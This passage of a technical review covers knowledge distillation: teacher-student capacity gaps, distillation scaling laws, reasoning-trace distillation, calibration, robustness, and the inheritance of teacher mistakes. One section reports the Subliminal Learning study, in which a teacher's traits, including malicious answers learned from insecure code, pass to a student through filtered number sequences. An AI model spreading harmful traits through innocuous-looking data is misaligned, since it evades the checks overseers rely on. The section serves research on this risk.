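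The papers' results on the teacher's training are compatible, although they too seem to disagree. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained six-layer teachers for 5, 10, 15 or 100 epochs and found that the more accurate ones taught better. In the early-stopping results, the best teacher had trained for an intermediate time.

### Do large teachers distinguish too little between wrong answers?

*Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to the soft labels rather than the student's size. It reports that larger teachers rank the wrong answers in much the same order as smaller ones but give them more similar probabilities. In one test on CIFAR-100, the standard deviation of the probabilities given to related wrong answers was 0.025 for a small ResNet and 0.008 for a much larger network, while both networks'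 rankings fitted a reference order about equally well.

They trace this to the networks' internal features. A larger network groups images of the same class more tightly and separates the classes more widely. An image of a dog then lies far from every other class, so the network gives "dog" a very high logit and gives the wrong classes low logits that are close to one another.

Suppose a large teacher gives the dog picture logits of 10 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 0 for "car". At temperature 4 the probabilities are about (0.82, 0.11, 0.07), so "cat" and "car" differ by only 0.04. For the smaller teacher with logits (6, 3, 0), the difference was 0.15. Raising the temperature to 20 gives the large teacher probabilities of (0.44, 0.29, 0.27), which makes the wrong answers more probable but brings their probabilities closer together. This may be why a temperature of 20 did not help in Cho and Hariharan's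 ordinary distillation, although the factor T² in the loss offsets part of the effect.

Li and colleagues instead use a higher temperature for the right answer than for the wrong ones. In the example, temperatures of 5 for "dog" and 4 for the others give (0.74, 0.16, 0.10), and the difference between "cat" and "car" grows to 0.06. Their best method chooses the temperatures separately for each training image to make the wrong answers' probabilities differ from one another as much as possible.

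They compared this with the other remedies on 12 pairs of teacher and student, across four image datasets:

| Training method | Average student accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 60.51% |
| Large teacher | 61.56% |
| Large teacher with early stopping | 61.74% |
| Large teacher with assistant | 61.87% |
| Small teacher | 62.50% |
| Large teacher with temperatures chosen per image | 64.04% |

Early stopping and assistants recovered at most a third of the accuracy lost by using the large teacher, so choosing a smaller teacher worked better. The per-image temperatures did even better, which supports Li and colleagues' explanation. But the small teacher in this comparison used a single ordinary temperature, so some of the gain may come from better temperatures in general, which might have helped the small teacher too.

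### A scaling law for language models

The capacity gap also appears in language models. In Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, a teacher with 7 billion parameters did better than one with 14 billion. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) studied the gap systematically, with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The students trained only to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, at temperature 1, on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text.

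They fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss on real text, where lower is better:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d · L₀))^(1/f)]^(−c₁f) · (A/N^a + B/D^b)^g

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses. N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L₀ is the loss the student would reach with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

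Everything after the first L_T is the extra loss from imperfect copying. This extra loss shrinks when the student is larger or has more data, but grows as the teacher improves. Suppose a better teacher lowers L_T from 2.40 to 2.30 but raises the extra loss from 0.10 to 0.25. The student's loss then rises from 2.50 to 2.55. The best teacher for a given student is the one at which a slight improvement would lower L_T by as much as it raises the extra loss.

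Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers of different sizes on different amounts of data and found that the student's loss depended smoothly on the teacher's loss alone, so the formula has no separate terms for the teacher's size and training data. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly should therefore produce equally good students if the two teachers have the same loss, but the small one takes less compute to run during distillation.

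This also means that the capacity gap depends on training as well as size. The middle factor depends on the ratio of L_T to L₀, which compares how well the teacher and the student learn from text, and both losses depend on model size and the amount of training. Busbridge and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with small networks. Widening the teacher first improved the student and then made it worse. Giving a teacher of fixed width more training data had the same effect. The early-stopping results on images also fit this explanation.

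They also prove that a better teacher can produce a worse student in a simple mathematical model. The target is a sum of several components, and the teacher can represent more of them than the student can. For both models, the sum of the squared coefficients has a fixed limit. Suppose the target has three components, each with a coefficient of 1, the limit is 1, and the student can represent only the first component. A teacher that can also represent only this component gives it a coefficient of 1. A better teacher that can represent all three gives each a coefficient of about 0.58. The student can copy only the first of these, so it ends up further from the target than it would with the weaker teacher, even though the better teacher is closer to the target.

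The language-model experiments support the view that stronger teachers are harder to copy. The KL divergence between teacher and student rose with the teacher's ability in every case. Cho and Hariharan found a less regular pattern on ImageNet.

Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only when the student's data or computation was below a threshold, which was higher for larger students. The teacher also had to exist already or have uses beyond training one student, because otherwise the computation needed to train it was better used to train the student directly. With enough data, ordinary training matched distillation from the best possible teacher and beat distillation from any other.

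This seems to conflict with the success of Beyer and colleagues' very long distillation runs. Busbridge and colleagues are unsure why, but note that Beyer's image models trained on the same pictures many times, while their own students rarely trained on repeated text. Their law also covers only students trained to match the teacher's full probability distributions, not those trained on text sampled from a teacher.

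### Learning from reasoning traces

Many recent students train on sampled text, often reasoning traces, in which a teacher writes out its steps before answering. Developers usually keep the traces that reach the right answer and fine-tune the student on them. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reported a capacity gap here too, both for larger teachers and for teachers that write longer traces. To compare two teachers, it used only mathematics problems that both had solved.

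*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated these experiments and added the students' scores before distillation. Most of the students scored lower after distillation than before, so the original comparison had mostly measured which teacher harmed its student less.

As a remedy, the 2025 paper proposed mixing traces from both teachers. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that the mixed training had used only a tenth as many weight updates as the training it was compared with. When they matched the number of updates, the student trained only on the stronger teacher's traces did as well as the student trained on the mix, or better.

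They chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, on which the teachers were on average over 30 points more accurate than the students. Each student trained on all of its teacher's traces that reached the correct answer. A task counted as showing a capacity gap if the weaker teacher produced the better student at the smallest sizes and this advantage shrank or reversed with larger students. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks, 8 of which showed a gap. With teachers that produced short and long traces, it helped on 10 tasks, only 2 of which showed a gap.

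Averages over all 15 tasks show where the teacher's size matters:

| Student parameters | Accuracy with 14B teacher | Accuracy with 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.7% | 45.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 67.2% | 69.6% |
| 3 billion | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| 7 billion | 78.4% | 80.2% |

Only the smallest student did better with the smaller teacher. With long traces, the average was 0.4 to 2.1 points higher at all four student sizes.

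Kajitsuka and colleagues advise developers to check first that distillation improves the student at all. If it does, and the available teachers differ substantially in performance, they recommend the stronger one. The first recommendation is well supported, but the evidence for the second comes mainly from two tasks, completing bracket sequences and sorting words, where the stronger teacher also supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct traces. When both teachers' students trained on the same problems, most of the stronger teacher's advantage disappeared.

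The conclusion that the gap does not consistently dominate is fair for trace length but less so for teacher size, where the gap appeared on 8 of 11 tasks. Most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task, so some of the eight may be noise. A repeat with three random seeds found no reliable gap, but it covered only four tasks, none of them among the eight. The smaller teacher is still worth trying when the student has about half a billion parameters and the two teachers have similar accuracy.

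## Which of the teacher's other properties does the student inherit?

Developers often want more from a student than accuracy. They may need its confidence to be reliable, or its answers to stay the same when an input changes in irrelevant ways. A student can match its teacher's accuracy without acquiring these properties, and it can also pick up the teacher's faults. As with agreement, measuring what the student inherited requires a control, here a model of the same size trained without the teacher.

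### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

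Suppose a model classifies 100 photographs. It is 90% confident about 60 of them and gets 48 right, or 80%. It is 60% confident about the other 40 and gets 26 right, or 65%. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points. The ECE uses only the top answer's probability, so it doesn't measure errors in the probabilities of the other answers.

Stanton and colleagues found that when the teacher was an ensemble, the student that copied it most closely was always the best calibrated. In their split-dataset experiment, the student trained on the teacher's training images had a higher expected calibration error than the one trained on images the teacher hadn't seen. The teacher's predictions are nearly certain on images it trained on, which probably made the student's predictions overconfident too.

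Copying the teacher's confidence closely helps the student's calibration only if the teacher is well calibrated. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) tested this with ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-100. When the loss applied the temperature to both models, as is usual, the student's expected calibration error (ECE) was almost identical to the teacher's. The student was generally much better calibrated than its teacher when the loss applied the temperature only to the teacher.

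The dog picture shows why. A teacher with logits (6, 3, 0) gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 at temperature 1 and 0.59 at temperature 4. If both models use temperature 4 in training, a perfect student learns the same logits and is 95% confident when it runs at temperature 1. If only the teacher uses temperature 4, the student learns to be 59% confident. The lower confidence is an improvement if the teacher was overconfident, but too high a temperature would make the student underconfident.

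*The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) first rescales the teacher's logits with one temperature to correct overconfidence, then distils as usual with a second temperature applied to both teacher and student. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers, so the teacher's accuracy stays the same.

Calibration can also fail to transfer. Huang (2026) gives an example with a large teacher and a small student in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*. To address this, Huang has the small model output a set of probability distributions that contains the large model's distribution with a chosen probability. Another method sends an input to the large model when the two models are unlikely to agree.

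### Calibration in language models

In their scaling-law study, Busbridge and colleagues tested calibration in language models directly. Their teachers, trained on ordinary text, had an ECE of only 0.4% to 0.6% on next-token predictions, so good calibration didn't require distillation. They then trained students with 198 million parameters in two ways.

Students trained on the teacher's full distribution were well calibrated, and more training text improved their calibration further. Students trained only on the teacher's top token were overconfident, and more text worsened their calibration. Suppose the teacher correctly predicts that a phrase continues with "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40% of the time. Its top token is always "tea", so a student trained on top tokens learns to predict "tea" with near certainty, although "tea" is right only 60% of the time. Training on tokens sampled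 from the teacher would avoid this bias, because "coffee" would appear in about 40% of the samples.

With larger teachers, well-calibrated students that were unsure of an answer tended to be less confident than their teachers. A weaker model is right less often, so it would be overconfident if it copied a strong teacher's confidence.

With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, storing the teacher's full distribution takes about 129 kilobytes for each position in the text. Developers can save space by keeping only the most probable tokens, but the student then learns to give every other token zero probability. When Busbridge and colleagues kept the top 128, the student's loss on real text rose by 0.11 nats. Giving the real next token 30% of the weight in training brought the loss back to within 0.01 nats of distillation with the full distribution.

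Many developers instead train on one sampled response per prompt. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that this reduces the variety in a student's answers to the same prompt, which should match the teacher's. They also found that it leaves large differences between students trained separately by the same procedure, when those differences should be small.

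Suppose that, in linear regression, a teacher adds random noise with variance σ² to each answer, and a student with p parameters learns from n of these noisy answers. The student gives one fixed answer to each input, so it doesn't inherit the teacher's randomness. But each student learns from a different sample of the noise, which affects its answers. On the training inputs, the student's expected squared distance from the noise-free teacher is σ²p/n. With 10 parameters and 100 examples, this is a tenth of the noise variance.

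Cui and Pei tested how noise in a teacher's responses affects its students by training 1,000 students on house-price data at each noise level. Differences between students grew with the noise variance, roughly in proportion for linear regression and faster for neural networks. Their simplest remedy is to average k teacher responses for each input, which divides the noise variance by k. Averaging makes students more consistent with one another, but it can't restore variety to a model that gives only one answer.

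### Robustness and distribution shift

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. In a photograph, the change may be too small for a person to notice. Ordinary distillation trains the student to match the teacher on unaltered photographs, so it does little to directly constrain how the student responds to altered ones.

In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2020), Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues tested whether students inherit resistance to adversarial attacks from teachers trained to resist them. Some students inherited much of this resistance from unaltered images alone, but not every robust teacher produced a robust student. Their own method alters each training image to fool the student, then trains the student to match the teacher's answer to the original image. These students resisted attacks better than networks of the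 same design adversarially trained without a teacher.

More recent evidence comes from language models that analyse computer code. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, cites work that used a testing method called MetaCompress to find students that kept their ordinary accuracy but were much more fragile than their teachers. In the worst case, an attack lowered the student's performance by 285% more than the teacher's, so if the teacher had lost 10 points, the student would have lost 38.5. Comparing students only with their teachers can't show whether distillation caused the fragility or whether any model of the student's size would have been as fragile.

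Distribution shift raises a similar problem. Wang also cites work on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), where a student's gains on familiar kinds of examples did not necessarily carry over to examples from other sources.

Other studies found that students acquire properties nobody had explicitly trained them to copy. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which the teacher had trained on images with altered colours, so its answers depended little on colour. Distillation made the student's answers less sensitive to colour too, even though the colours in the student's own training images were unaltered. Distillation also transferred weaknesses. Adversarial images designed to fool the teacher fooled its distilled students more often than they fooled similar networks trained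 independently. The strength of these effects varied with the property and the distillation method.

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* cites earlier work in particle physics on LorentzNet, a network whose design makes its answers independent of the observer's speed. Students distilled from it became more accurate and less sensitive to changes in that speed.

These cases probably differ in whether the distillation data reveal the property. Ordinary photographs show cars in many colours, so a teacher that ignores colour gives similar soft labels to red and blue cars, and the student can learn to ignore colour too. But such photographs contain almost no adversarial alterations, so the student may learn little about how the teacher responds to them. Goldblum and colleagues' method supplies the missing examples. The student must also be able to represent the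 property, and the training target must preserve it, as the top-token experiment shows for calibration.

### Is the teacher's information needed at all?

Mason-Williams and colleagues tested how much of distillation's benefit depends on what the teacher has learned. One control, described earlier, was an independent model that started from the teacher's initial weights and trained on the labels. A second control kept the distillation loss but replaced the teacher's soft labels with a uniform distribution. With 100 classes, this distribution gives each class a probability of 1% for every image. It carries no information about the image, but it still discourages the student from becoming too confident.

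They tried weights of 10%, 50% and 90% for the teacher term. The table gives the best test accuracy for each method. The student had the same architecture as the teacher except on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 taught a ResNet-18.

| Task | Independent model | Distilled student | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 60.5% | 60.5% | 60.7% |
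| TinyImageNet, augmented training | 64.0% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| Spoken words | 87.0% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| City sounds | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| Next character in Shakespeare | 57.4% | 58.3% | 57.8% |
| ImageNet | 68.0% | 70.3% | 68.4% |

The uniform target gave the best accuracy in all the tests on house numbers, TinyImageNet and sounds, but the real teacher was better on Shakespeare and ImageNet. So better accuracy alone doesn't show that a student learned anything from its teacher. The uniform target also needs a suitable weight. At a weight of 90%, it lowered accuracy on augmented TinyImageNet to 40.0%.

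These students had labels for all the training data. When Lanzillotta and colleagues gave students labels for only a tenth of the images, the students gained far more from a real teacher than from uniform softening. The teacher's information seems to matter much more when the student has few labels of its own.

### Copying the teacher's mistakes

Mason-Williams and colleagues then measured agreement separately on images the teacher got right and images it got wrong. Distillation from an ordinary TinyImageNet teacher raised agreement on the teacher's mistakes by only about 0.2 percentage points over the best control. When the teacher was trained on heavily altered images, agreement on its mistakes rose by about 12 points, far more than agreement on its correct answers did.

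The teachers' accuracy on their own training images explains much of this difference. The ordinary teacher was 99.98% accurate on its images, so its soft labels added little to the true labels. The teacher trained on altered images was 84% accurate on its images, so it gave the student many wrong answers to learn.

At temperature 1, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal a weighted average of the label and the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher mistakes a dog for a cat and gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) for "dog", "cat" and "car". If the teacher's probabilities get 50% of the weight, the average is (0.60, 0.35, 0.05), and "dog" still has the highest probability. At 90%, the average is (0.28, 0.63, 0.09), so the student learns the teacher's mistake.

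An experiment with a deliberately faulty teacher shows the same effect. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a small language model on Shakespeare with every "the" changed to "tha". They then counted how the students completed words beginning with "th":

| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Independent model | 106 | 665 |
| Student, 10% teacher weight | 106 | 676 |
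| Student, 50% teacher weight | 199 | 583 |
| Student, 90% teacher weight | 436 | 344 |

The student copied the fault almost completely when the teacher had most of the weight, but not when the teacher had little. With the uniform target at 90% weight, the student produced "tha" only 127 times, so the change in the loss alone cannot explain the result.

Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation transfers mistakes disproportionately, and they call this a safety concern. In the Shakespeare experiments with ordinary teachers, the rise in agreement on correct answers was about 2.4 times as large when the student was as wide as the teacher as when it was 10% as wide. The rise in agreement on mistakes was more than 5 times as large.

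But distillation can raise agreement on the teacher's mistakes more than agreement on its correct answers without making the student less accurate. Competent models already agree on most easy questions. If an independent model matches 95% of the teacher's correct answers, distillation can raise that figure by at most 5 percentage points, while agreement on the teacher's mistakes usually starts much lower. A student may also replace its own wrong answer with the teacher's wrong answer, which doesn't change its accuracy. On augmented TinyImageNet, the student that copied the teacher most closely was 64.2% accurate, compared with 64.0% for the independent model.

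The jet-tagging study counted mistakes directly. Its models must accept particle jets produced by top quarks and reject background jets from other particles. With the threshold set to accept half of the real top-quark jets, these are the background jets that a small Transformer wrongly accepted, with and without its strongest teacher:

| Background jets | Without teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
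| Teacher correctly rejects | 303 | 100 |
| Teacher wrongly accepts | 211 | 235 |
| Total mistakes | 514 | 335 |

Distillation removed 203 mistakes and added 24. The pattern held for all 30 teacher-student pairs. The inherited mistakes were also specific to the teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher had accepted it.

The test set has about 200,000 background jets, and the teacher wrongly accepts about 310 of them. Distillation therefore raised the student's agreement with the teacher by about 8 percentage points on the teacher's mistakes, but by only about 0.1 points on its correct rejections. By the measure that Mason-Williams and colleagues use, the student copied the teacher's mistakes much more strongly than its correct rejections, yet the student made 35% fewer mistakes overall.

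Distillation from a weaker teacher, ParT, helped less, removing 98 of the same student's mistakes and adding 43. Even a strong teacher did harm on one group of inputs, the top-quark jets it was least confident about. It mistook about half of them for background, and distillation pulled its students towards those mistakes. Whether inherited mistakes matter therefore depends on how many the teacher makes, how many others distillation removes, and how serious each one is, since even a rare mistake can be unacceptable in a medical system.

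### Subliminal learning

A student can also acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, as Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI language model, to love owls, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that was not in the required format and trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

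Harmful traits could spread in the same way. One teacher had trained on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers removed numbers with obvious negative associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

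The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The numbers therefore probably didn't contain a hidden message about owls that any model could read. A mathematical argument explains why the shared starting point matters. Suppose both models start from weights θ₀, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs change by approximately JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs depend on the weights. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

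η · Jᵀ J Δ

where η is a small positive number. The product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. To a first approximation, the student never moves against the teacher's change in weights, whatever the inputs, and it usually moves partly along it. If the teacher acquired a trait through one small training step, the student's step also tends to strengthen that trait. A student with a different base model has a different J, so the argument no longer applies.

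Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small image classifier. They gave the network extra outputs that had nothing to do with digits and trained the student to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified more than half of handwritten digits correctly, but only if it had started from the teacher's initial weights.

Stanton and colleagues found that shared initial weights did not make an image student's predictions closer to its teacher's. This doesn't necessarily contradict the argument above, which assumes small changes, whereas their teacher had trained for a long time and moved far from its starting point. The two studies also measured different things. A student can acquire one narrow tendency, such as a preference for owls, while disagreeing with its teacher on many other questions, so low overall fidelity doesn't guarantee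 that a student is free of a particular trait.

### Reporting what distillation loses

Because accuracy can hide these changes, Wang proposes that distillation papers include a "Distillation Loss Statement". It would list the student's intended use, the main performance measure, and the other abilities the use requires. It would also report how well the student preserved those abilities under difficult conditions, what it lost, and why those losses are acceptable. For a medical assistant, the tests might cover calibration and whether the model declines to answer when a patient's information is incomplete. For a student trained on private data, the tests might check whether the student inherited examples its teacher memorized.

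Wang doesn't require students to preserve everything, since some teacher behaviour is undesirable and some abilities are hard to measure, especially when developers can't inspect the teacher's probabilities. Wang defines a loss as a difference between teacher and student on inputs where the ability matters. But a difference can be an improvement, as when a student is better calibrated than its teacher, so a report of a loss should identify which model did better. It should also include results for a model of the student's size trained without the teacher. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether distillation caused the loss or reduced one that a small model would have had anyway.
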